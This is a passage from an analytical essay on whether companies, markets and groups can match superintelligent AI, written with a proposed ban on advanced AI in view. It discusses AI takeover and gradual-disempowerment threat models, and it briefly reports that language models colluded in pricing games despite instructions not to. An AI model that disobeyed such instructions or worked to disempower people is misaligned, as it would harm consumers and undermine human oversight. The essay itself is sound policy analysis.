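The most detailed reply to the claim is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work whose articles on AI safety are mostly by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It points out that the people inside a company don't all work towards the same goal. An executive may give up a profit for fear of personal legal liability. If a company had a rival's chief executive assassinated, the people who took the greatest legal risks would receive only part of the benefit. Arbital accepts that some companies, such as tobacco firms, have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but argues that their staff might still object if pursuing the company's goal meant their own deaths.

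Companies are not especially good at surviving, either. Stross says that the typical lifespan of a company on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20. Takeovers probably explain part of the fall, and a business can continue under a new owner, but these lifespans are still short for organisations that supposedly seek their own survival.

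A defender could reply that no single company has to be consistent. Companies that fail to bring in revenue disappear, so the survivors look as if they had pursued revenue all along, even if some of their managers were lazy and lucky. This selection makes the whole population of companies an optimiser, but it doesn't mean that any one company will be ingenious. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes systems that reliably bring about some result without looking for new ways to do it, such as a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. The institute's rule book can similarly keep 5,000 people working towards a goal, but if the usual route is blocked, one of them has to think of another.

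The best evidence for the second step may be Stross's account of the car. Together with oil, road building and insurance, the car industry has reshaped cities and foreign policy, though Stross doesn't think it is a pure maximiser by itself. About 1.25 million people die on the roads each year, a total nobody chose. Stross also notes that governments forced manufacturers to make cars much safer and cleaner. The harm was enormous and went on for generations, but it developed slowly enough for governments to respond.

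### What companies do better than people

Whether a company outperforms people depends on the work. Arbital compares companies with a list of properties that might make an advanced AI dangerous.

| Property | How companies do, according to Arbital |
|---|---|
| Work that many people can do at the same time | Far better than any individual |
| Work that people cannot divide in this way | Usually no better than a very good individual |
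| General reasoning, strategic awareness and deceiving people | Yes, because their members can do these things |
| Solutions that outsiders could not foresee | Generally no, unless members know something secret |
| Forecasts that no human could predictably improve | No, except perhaps in a few companies with internal prediction markets |
| Strategies that no human could improve | No |
| Improving their own basic ways of thinking | Very little |
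| Speed of thought | No faster than their members |

Aircraft design belongs in the first row. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on wings, engines and software at once. Go belongs in the second row. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. The company could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would probably not play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion. Something similar happened in chess in 1999, when Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. A single game against a crowd of strangers is weak evidence, though, and the crowd held out for 62 moves.

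The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the underlying limit in 1967, when he was considering how much faster a computer becomes with extra processors. Let *s* be the share of a job that people must do in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before. If *N* people divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one person by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*).

If 5 per cent of a job is sequential, the institute's 5,000 people can finish it only about 20 times faster than one person, and hiring another million would barely help. If only 0.1 per cent is sequential, they can do it about 830 times faster. Both figures are too high, because the formula leaves out the time and information lost when people pass work to one another.

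Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, borrows a distinction from computer networking. Throughput is how much work a system completes in a given time, and latency is how long one piece of work takes. Companies can have enormous throughput, but their latency is no better than a person's and usually much worse. Miles thinks this is a large part of why governments can control them.

Miles also considers tasks that need one good idea. A group can ask everyone for an idea and choose the best. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of two independent ideas averages about 111, the best of 100 about 150, and the best of 5,000 about 174. Going from 100 people to 5,000 adds only 24 points. In practice the gain would be smaller, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas.

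Somebody also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake, but that helped it win the game. A committee would probably have rejected that move if one of its members had suggested it. But this objection is much weaker when a group can test ideas instead of voting on them. The institute's chemists don't have to understand why a strange enzyme works if they can put it in a beaker with some plastic and measure what happens.

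Arbital's claim about strategy is harder to assess. It says companies are usually strategically "dumber than their smartest employee", and often seem dumber than even their chief executives. Its explanation is plausible: prediction markets can combine many people's forecasts, but nobody has found a comparable way to combine their strategic judgement. But it offers no data, and other people's strategies often look foolish in hindsight.

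### Are companies and AI dangerous in the same way?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answers Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander agrees that companies and superintelligent machines would both be non-human optimisers. He writes that everyone at Facebook knows users enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge. He disagrees that this resemblance makes fears about AI absurd, because stars resemble fusion power plants in many ways and nobody thinks this proves that such plants are impossible.

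Most of Chiang's essay is about companies, and some readers replied under the post that he was writing about capitalism and had no quarrel with AI safety. But he does say that fears about AI are not evidence of a real threat, and Alexander's objection to that claim succeeds. The objection doesn't show that companies are harmless, and Chiang's claim that they do harm is the part of his argument that matters for a ban.

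Grace tests the standard argument that superhuman AI would lead to catastrophe by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Most of the premises still look plausible, but few people expect corporations to destroy humanity. She concludes that the original argument must depend on some further difference between the two. Perhaps companies are safer because they are made of people, or because they are not intelligent or coherent enough.

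Arbital lists several such differences. A superintelligent program could think much faster than people, run perfectly cooperative copies of itself, rewrite its own methods of thinking, and solve problems that need one large mind instead of many small ones that have to talk. Two companies that are two months apart remain close competitors, but a two-month lead could give an AI project an overwhelming advantage if its system begins to think thousands of times faster than its developers. The fourth step of the argument is therefore wrong as it stands, because a company with a bad goal and superhuman output can still lack the properties that would make a superintelligence so hard to stop, and it cannot get them by hiring more people.

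### What defenders can say

Defenders could object that Arbital compares companies with the wrong thing. Grace argues that humans get their power mainly from sharing discoveries and coordinating, and much less from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. If so, a company could be extremely dangerous even if it is no cleverer than its best employee.

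They could also say that a company only has to be faster than the people trying to stop it. Stross gives the example of Uber, which had spread around the world by the time the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service, eight years after the company was founded. Regulators also tend to recruit from the industries they oversee, since few other people understand them. The argument is convincing for market share but much less so for an attempt to seize power. As Arbital points out, companies live among governments, rivals and trading partners that think as fast as they do. Governments can also respond to an armed attack within hours, even when they take years to regulate a company.

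The most important reply is that companies can use tools. Arbital set its Go example in 2010, when the best players could still beat any program. Today a company could buy a program that beats every human, and the rules in *Keep the Future Human* would leave that program legal. Under a ban like that, Arbital's example would no longer show a weakness in companies. Miles assumes that companies don't use AI, which is reasonable for his purpose but excludes the case that matters here.

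This does not apply to every task. A program can learn Go by playing millions of games against itself because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, but nobody can practise overthrowing a government that way. Grace suspects that people with tools may do nearly as well as an independent AI on large, one-off tasks, because operating a tool takes little time compared with the whole job. She expects an independent AI to keep its advantage when a strategic situation changes quickly.

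### Aircraft problems and Go problems

Bostrom distinguishes problems that groups can split up from problems whose parts all depend on one another. Aircraft design is the first kind and Go is the second. Several of the dangerous capabilities involve both kinds of problem.

Designing a weapon is mostly like designing an aircraft, because tests can show the designers what works even when they don't understand why. If a ban on AI leaves a serious gap, it is probably in weapon design. Acquiring the materials in secret is more like playing Go, because investigators look for suspicious purchases and change their methods when they find one.

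Large organisations are similarly better suited to some parts of a cyberattack than others. Thousands of people can search different programs for flaws, and they can test an attack on a machine of their own instead of asking a committee to judge it. Once the attackers are inside a real network, the defenders can respond, and a faster opponent has a great advantage over a larger one.

Adding staff to a mass persuasion campaign doesn't make any one conversation more persuasive, because each speaker still has to listen, think and answer in sequence. The campaign can teach every speaker the arguments that worked best for others, so the average speaker may become almost as persuasive as the best ones, but the campaign has no obvious way to go far beyond that.

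AI researchers can run many experiments at once, but they often need the results of one round before they can design the next. A company cannot speed up its employees' brains so that they start the next round a thousand times faster. The feedback loop in AI is so worrying because it could make that kind of speedup possible.

Disempowering humanity is the clearest example of a Go problem, and no program could work out the strategy for the group unless the ban had failed. A group that tried would need a better strategy than its opponents, though not a strategist better than the best human. But its opponents would include governments, which have armies and can hire strategists who are just as good and think just as fast.

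## What can a market work out or bring about that no trader in it intends?

Traders who pursue only their own aims can together produce results that none of them planned, and some of those results look like the work of a capable planner. This can happen even though a market is probably not an agent in List and Pettit's sense. A ban on AI would not prevent such results if ordinary people and simple software are enough to produce them.

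### Hayek on prices

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic explanation in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central planning. A planner who knew every resource, preference and method of production would face only a problem of logic, he writes, but in reality this knowledge is scattered among many people in small, incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty. Statistics can't convey this kind of knowledge to a central planner, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality.

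The people on the spot therefore have to make the decisions, but they don't know what is happening elsewhere. Hayek argues that they need to know very little. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price goes up, and a manufacturer who buys tin uses less without having to know which of these happened. Some manufacturers switch to a substitute, which raises its price, and people who use the substitute begin to economise too. Soon tens of thousands of people have adjusted in roughly the right direction, though nobody gave an order and perhaps only a handful of them know the cause. Hayek compares these people to an engineer who watches a few dials instead of the whole machine. He accepts that their adjustments are never perfect.

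*Error is Obvious, Coordination is the Puzzle* interprets Hayek as saying that market institutions carry most of the cognitive burden and individuals carry much less. Markets matter to a ban for this reason, and also because a price reflects how badly buyers want something but not why, which Hayek mentions only as a virtue. If the institute of 5,000 buys a great deal of some chemical, the price rises and producers make more of it, whether the institute wants to dissolve plastic or poison a city. Sellers can ask what the chemical is for, and the law requires them to ask about some dangerous materials, but the market can supply a project whose purpose none of the suppliers knows.

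### Traders who bid at random

Hayek's manufacturers are sensible people who notice prices. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) replaced human traders with programs that did not observe prices or anything else about the market.

The idea came from a course on program trading. Business students had written trading programs and wanted their teachers to enter one too. According to *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022), the teachers' strategy took one line of code. A seller's program picked a random price between the item's cost and $200, and a buyer's program picked a random price between zero and the item's value to that buyer. The programs had no memory and did not learn. Their only restriction was that they could not propose a trade at a loss.

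*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes Gode and Sunder's full experiment. Twelve traders, some buyers and some sellers, dealt in an unnamed commodity, and each knew only their own values or costs. Anyone could make an offer at any time, and when a bid met or exceeded an asking price, the two traded at whichever of the two prices had been offered first. Gode and Sunder ran five such markets with different patterns of supply and demand, and compared three kinds of trader: graduate business students, random programs with the no-loss restriction, and random programs without it.

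They measured allocative efficiency, the total gain from actual trades divided by the largest total gain possible. If a buyer values an item at $100 and it costs the seller $40, their trade adds $60, however they split it. The students and the random programs with the restriction both reached about 99 per cent. Without the restriction, the programs reached no more than about 90 per cent, and their prices didn't settle. Sunder says that he and Gode assumed they had made a programming error and spent months looking for it. They found many bugs, but fixing them didn't change the result.

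Simple mathematics mostly explains how traders without skill can capture nearly all the possible gain from trade. Suppose a buyer values an item at 1, a seller's cost is 0, and each names a random price between 0 and 1. The bid is at least as high as the asking price half the time, so a single round captures 50 per cent of the possible gain on average. If they keep naming new random prices until they trade, the chance that they have traded after *k* rounds is 1 − (1/2)^*k*, or 99.9 per cent after ten rounds.

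The wrong person may still get the item. Suppose the seller faces one buyer who values it at 1 and a large crowd who each value it at *v*, which is less than 1. All of them bid at random up to their own value, and the highest bid wins. In a large crowd somebody will bid very close to *v*, so the best buyer loses with probability *v*. When that happens, the trade adds *v* instead of 1. The expected loss is

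*v* × (1 − *v*),

which is never more than a quarter. A crowd that wants the item nearly as much as the best buyer will often win, but then little is lost. A crowd that hardly wants it seldom wins. The traders don't weigh these things against each other, but the rule that the highest bid wins has that effect. Sunder gives 75 per cent as the minimum expected efficiency under this rule, and 81 per cent if sellers can also name prices. Handing out the items at random could bring it close to zero.

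### How unintelligent were the traders?

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that when supply and demand are not symmetrical, the average price among random traders can be far from the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand. In an extreme case, there are more sellers than buyers, each seller's cost is $50, and each buyer values the item at $100. Competition should push the price down to $50. But the random sellers never ask for less than $50 and usually ask for more, so the average price is higher. Every buyer still gets an item, so the market is perfectly efficient even though its price is misleading. Cliff and Bruten then gave the trading programs a very simple ability to learn from recent trades, and the programs' prices came much closer to those of human traders.

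This is a more serious problem for Hayek's argument than for the efficiency figure, because his tin users rely on the price to judge how scarce tin is. In the experiment, nobody outside the market uses the price.

A second criticism concerns the no-loss restriction, which Gode and Sunder treated as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that no exchange could enforce it. An exchange can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but it can't stop her from overpaying, because it doesn't know what the goods are worth to her. The restriction is therefore good sense that the programmers built into the traders. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* likewise finds that these traders are more rational than their name suggests. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the prices converged. The typical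 standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 in their simulations of random traders and 1.70 in experiments with people.

These criticisms narrow the claim, but traders who know what an item is worth to them and refuse to lose money can still capture nearly all the gains from trade, with no strategy, memory or idea of what the others are doing. This remains a clear example of a competent whole made of very simple parts. But the task was to match buyers with sellers, and the experimenters had supplied every value and cost in advance, so no trader had to discover or design anything. Sunder adds that efficiency falls when several markets are linked and traders hold stocks between them, and a real economy has an enormous number of linked markets.

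### Secrets in share prices

Real markets can do something that the random traders couldn't, which is to reveal facts that people outside a small circle don't know.

In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian and his colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, wanted to identify a secret ingredient of the new hydrogen bomb. By Alchian's account in Lawrence University's *Special EconTea* (2014), his colleague Herman Kahn wouldn't tell him, so he requested a government yearbook on commerce at the library. He then followed the share prices of companies that produced the candidate materials. One company's shares rose from about $2 to about $10 while the others changed little. Acquisition Talk's *Alchian discovers classified nuclear data in 1954 using stock prices* (2020) records that he circulated a paper and the head of RAND telephoned to say that they had to suppress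 it. Newhard's *The stock market speaks* (2014) confirms that Alchian had identified the right material from public information alone. Newhard says the authorities confiscated and destroyed the paper, but Alchian remembered putting it away himself.

None of the investors intended to reveal a military secret. Presumably some of them knew that the company had large new orders, or knew somebody who did. Alchian supplied the list of candidates and the idea of looking, and without him the rise would have looked like any other rise in a small company's shares. People also tell this story because his guess was right. Small companies' shares rise fivefold for many reasons, and nobody writes papers about the wrong conclusions economists draw from those rises.

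The other famous case began in public view on 28 January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch. In *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market* (2003), Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin studied trading in the shares of the shuttle's four main contractors. All four stocks fell within minutes. Sellers of Morton Thiokol, which made the solid-fuel boosters, so outnumbered buyers that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in its shares. Thiokol ended the day down nearly 12 per cent, while the other three were down only about 3 per cent. In June a presidential commission blamed a seal in one of Thiokol's boosters.

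Maloney and Mulherin found none of the large trading profits that well-informed insiders might have made, so how the information got into the price remains unclear. Some traders may have thought that a booster was the most likely thing to explode. Identifying one company out of four was also much easier than the commission's task, and the share price couldn't show which part had failed or how to repair it.

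Market prices could help people evade a ban or help inspectors enforce it. A group trying to build a weapon could learn secrets from prices, as Alchian did. But if the group bought unusual materials in large quantities, its purchases might move a price that an inspector was watching.

### Questions that nobody can trade on

Traders could rank the Challenger contractors because each contractor had shares, but no share price depends on whether a given enzyme will dissolve a given plastic. An exchange could create a prediction market on that question, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. However, somebody has to write the question first, and other people have to care enough to trade. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that these markets attract little trading except on prominent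 questions, and that information moves a price only if someone can trade on it at an acceptable cost.

Traders also need a reason to gather information. If prices already revealed everything, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz concluded in 1980 that prices can reveal only part of what people know. The institute's clients could offer a large prize for the enzyme instead, and prizes often work well, but then chemists do the thinking and the market only provides a way to pay them. A market is even less suited to planning the overthrow of a government, since the plotters can't invite strangers to bet on the plan's weak points without revealing it.

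Two mathematical results also challenge economists' usual assumption that prices rise when goods are short and fall when there is a surplus until every market balances. Sunder, who defends the theory, mentions both. Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that even very simple economies may never reach equilibrium in this way, and Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that traders can gain by misreporting what they want.

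Computer scientists later asked how much calculation it takes to find equilibrium prices. In 2009 Shang-Hua Teng and three colleagues proved that, for a broad class of markets, the problem is as hard as any in a family called PPAD. Every PPAD problem has a solution, but no known method can solve all of them in a reasonable time, and most experts doubt that one exists. If real traders could always find the equilibrium quickly, a computer could copy what they do and find it quickly too. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and real markets may be much easier or may get by with rough answers. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that a market can solve any allocation problem, however large.

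### Twenty minutes in May 2010

A market can also harm its own traders. J. Bradford DeLong, in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls markets "slow-AI" systems and says they can be efficient in a narrow technical sense while their results are socially catastrophic. But markets can move quickly, as the American stock market did in the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2.32 p.m. a large fund began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. It used a program that was set to sell, each minute, 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute,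 with no limit on price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly tried to get rid of them, but sold largely to each other. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program's formula counted all of this as volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If traders passed the same contracts around twice as fast, it would try to sell 1,800, even though there were no new buyers.

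Futures prices fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and the fall spread to individual shares. Some trading firms switched their programs off, which left almost no genuine offers to buy. Shares in sound companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. At 2.45 p.m. the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, and by about 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier values. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the trades made at the most extreme prices.

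Nobody in this account wanted a crash. The fund wanted protection, and the high-frequency traders wanted small, quick profits. A possible exception is Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed to it. He meant to deceive other traders, but there is no sign that he wanted the whole market to collapse.

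The flash crash is a weak model for a catastrophe, since a five-second pause was enough to reverse it. But it does show that a market can react far faster than any of its human members when programs place the orders, even fairly simple ones. Such a market is an exception to the reassuring view of groups that Miles gives when he says a company is no quicker than the people in it and usually much slower.

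### Programs that keep prices high

Programs can also push prices in their owners' favor for years. Rival companies that agree to keep prices high usually break competition law, which forbids some combinations of acts that would be lawful separately. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three colleagues asked whether simple learning programs would keep prices high without any agreement.

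They simulated two competing sellers. Each used Q-learning, a method from the 1980s in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The sellers had 15 prices to choose from, and the situation was simply the pair of prices from the previous round. That makes 225 situations and 15 possible actions, or 3,375 numbers in each table. After every round the program updated one of them:

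new value = (1 − *a*) × old value + *a* × (profit this round + *d* × best value available next round).

Here *a* controls how fast the program learns and *d* controls how much weight it gives future profit. At first the programs mostly tried prices at random, and over time they relied more on their tables. They could not send each other messages, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

Calvano and his colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100 per cent, the profit of a monopoly. The programs typically reached 70 to 90 per cent. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to high prices. This retaliation made the first cut unprofitable, which is how human cartels discourage their members from undercutting each other.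 With four sellers instead of two, the programs still reached a little over 50 per cent.

The obvious weakness is that the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle down in the main experiment, which would be 97 years for companies that changed their prices once an hour. Companies could train their programs in a simulation first, but the real market would differ from it. The programs have also improved since then. Chen and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which language models colluded in pricing games even when instructed not to. They also cite evidence that the rules of an auction or a sales platform affect whether programs collude, so collusion isn't inevitable.

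The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (first circulated in 2020), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues inferred which stations used pricing software from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station altered its prices. Many of these changes happened in 2017, when the software became widely available. In the 2020 version, stations that had adopted it and faced local competition raised their profit margins by about 9 per cent on average, while those with no competitor nearby did not. Where two stations competed, margins rose by about 28 per cent if both had adopted the software, and didn't change if only one had. The increase appeared about a year after adoption, which would fit programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. But the researchers never saw the programs, so they couldn't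 rule out that managers had learned this instead.

RealPage, a company in Texas, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases and that its recommendations helped them avoid competing on rent. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost tenants an average of about $70 a month in the buildings that used it. In October 2025 about two dozen landlords and managers, led by Greystar, agreed to pay more than $141 million in total to settle tenants' lawsuits. A month later the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, with no fine or admission of wrongdoing. RealPage's software would have to stop using competitors' current private data to set rents, and any private data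 it trained on would have to be at least a year old. A monitor would check compliance.

RealPage is a weaker example of an unintended outcome than the Q-learning programs, because the government argued that the people involved knew what they were doing. But it shows how a group can arrive at a shared price without meeting. Each landlord bought a lawful tool and followed its recommendations, and no tenant could tell from one lease that many landlords were using the same program.

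### Would a ban treat these programs as AI?

The EU definition is the most detailed one in force. Its main test is whether a program infers how to produce its outputs or only follows rules that people wrote.

| Program | AI under the EU definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random traders of Gode and Sunder | No | One fixed rule and a random number |
| Selling program of May 2010 | Probably not | A fixed percentage of recent volume |
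| Q-learning sellers | Yes | They learn a pricing policy from their results |
| German petrol software | Probably, for products that learn | The programs are secret, so nobody outside can be sure |
| RealPage's software | Probably | It uses statistical models of past data to recommend rents |

Even where the answer is yes, no proposed ban on ASI would prohibit the program. Each of the five programs does one kind of task and pursues a goal that somebody else chose, so they are narrow tools. A threshold based on computation would be far too high to cover them. If a Q-learning seller needs about 100 operations per round, two sellers use around 1.7 × 10⁸ operations in 850,000 rounds. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval starting at 10²² operations, roughly 60 trillion times more.

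Whether a program counts as AI also isn't a very good guide to whether it causes harm. The selling program that helped cause a crash within minutes probably wasn't AI, while the Q-learning programs, which are AI, harmed nobody because they ran in a simulation. Regulators in the real cases looked at other things, such as trading speed, limits on price movements and the sharing of private data.

### Why institutions serve people

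In each of these real cases, people were able to step in. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose that ability even if no AI tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore their interests for long. If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears, and any company or state that insists on using people will fall behind those that don't. People then have less money and bargaining power, so they also find it harder to steer institutions deliberately. Losing influence over one institution also weakens people's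 influence over others, for example when companies that no longer need workers pay for lobbying against laws that protect workers. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence over the future, and might die as a result.

One of their comparisons is with states that depend on oil revenue. These governments don't have to bargain with taxpayers, and they are often less accountable. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. That might mean good institutions can survive when a government stops depending on taxpayers, if they are already strong.

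Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied when the paper came out that he doubted this kind of failure was plausible if developers can cheaply make each AI do what its user wants. He argued that people who own capital or hold votes could then have AI systems watch over their interests, and would see the danger coming. Kulveit and colleagues think competition could still force everyone to go along, because a company whose AI protects people at the expense of profit loses to one whose AI doesn't. The two sides disagree largely about whether people who see a bad outcome coming can coordinate to stop it, and history has many examples of both success and failure.

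Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work, which takes some freedom to begin with. Slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved and still treated them with great cruelty.

Under a ban on advanced AI, most of the argument would no longer apply, because the institute would still need its 5,000 specialists, and they could still resign, strike or talk to a journalist. But narrow tools can reduce the number of people an institution needs for particular jobs, including important ones such as surveillance. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, and a larger number of informants, to watch some 16 million people. If cameras and face-recognition software let a tenth of those employees do the same watching, a government would have far fewer people to keep loyal.

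## How far can a group of people outperform its best member?

Prices let a market use what its traders know without anyone collecting it. Most groups have to pool their members' knowledge more directly, and the simplest way is to vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how much a group can gain by voting.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, only one of them right. Each of *n* voters, an odd number, picks the right answer with probability *p*, and nobody's choice depends on anyone else's. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is

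C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above half of *n* gives the probability that the majority is right.

If each voter in a group of three is right 60 per cent of the time, all three will be right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two will be right 43.2 per cent of the time, so the majority will be right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 11 voters, the majority is right 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98 per cent of the time. The effect reverses if voters are right less than half the time. If each of the 101 is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

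A crowd of ordinary voters can therefore beat an expert. About 40 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time do as well as one person who is right 90 per cent of the time. But in a small group, voting can waste the expert's knowledge. If the expert and two ordinary voters each get one vote, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time, because the two ordinary voters are sometimes both wrong and outvote the expert. If the group knows who the expert is, it could weight the votes instead. The best weight for each person is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the person is right. This gives the expert about 5.4 votes for each ordinary voter's one, so the expert decides every question and the group of three is only as good as the expert alone.

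### When everybody makes the same mistake

These results depend heavily on the voters being independent. Suppose the evidence is misleading on one question in five, so that each voter is right only 30 per cent of the time on those questions and 67.5 per cent of the time on the rest. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time. But a majority of 101 voters will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it scores about 80 per cent instead of 98. Adding another million voters would not raise that score. If everybody repeats the same newspaper, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as each of its members.

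Shared errors do similar damage when people estimate a number and the group takes the average. If everyone's errors have the same spread, average out to zero and have a correlation of *r* with one another, *n* people are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent people. With a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred people are worth about nine independent ones, and 5,000 are worth ten.

The institute of 5,000 could easily have this problem because all its biochemists use the same structure predictor. If the program gets a protein wrong, most of them will too, and a vote among them will make the mistake look like a consensus. The institute would do better to hire a few chemists who work with different methods, or to test the protein in a laboratory.

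A vote also needs a list of options. Condorcet's voters can choose between two enzymes, but voting will not produce a third that nobody has thought of.

### Do some groups have a general intelligence?

Most groups talk before they decide, so members can correct one another's mistakes but can also spread them. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* distinguishes the wisdom of crowds, where someone combines many independent judgements, from what groups achieve when their members respond to one another. Psychologists have argued since 2010 about how to measure the ability of groups that talk.

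People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor of intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, thought of uses for a brick, discussed a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a difficult text. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores. The factor also predicted how well the groups played draughts on a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. In the second study, it predicted performance on an architectural design task less well, with a correlation of 0.28.

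Surprisingly, having intelligent members hardly seemed to help. The factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups did better if their members spoke about equally often and were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups with more women also did better, apparently because women scored higher on the photograph test.

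*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from three studies with 106 groups. Here too, groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, but the members' average intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bates and Gupta found no significant effect from turn-taking, sensitivity to emotions or the number of women.

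The largest body of data supports Woolley. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. On average, a single factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in scores. The way members worked together predicted this factor best, followed by individual skill and then the make-up of the group. However, Woolley was one of the researchers, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that all 22 studies came from the same team. About half were unpublished, and the analysis left out published studies by other researchers, most of which disagreed with the team's conclusions.

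In an earlier review, *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found that every attempt by Woolley or her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. They then combined data from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on later tasks, so it accounted for about 7 per cent of the differences in performance. The correlation for average intelligence was lower, at 0.06, but that estimate came from only five samples, and earlier reviews had put it at 0.28. Most of the studies were too small to detect effects of this size reliably.

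Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. Rowe and colleagues found two factors in their own experiment with 29 groups of students, which resembled the usual distinction between reasoning ability and acquired knowledge. Woolley and Riedl have since revised their account. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) fitted a new model to data from 22 studies with the same number of people and groups, and found that collective memory, attention and reasoning underlie the general factor.

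We can't infer much from this about how far a group can outperform its best member. The factor ranks groups against one another, so even a group with a very high score may do worse than its cleverest member would alone. The studies also mostly used groups of two to six people who worked together for an hour or two.

### Recognising a right answer

A better clue comes from Blanchard and colleagues, who had 105 pairs of students take several tests, first individually and then together. One test contained number puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Individuals got 48 per cent of these puzzles right on average, while pairs got 70 per cent. On a test of Australian geography with two possible answers per question, individuals got 71 per cent right and pairs got 75 per cent.

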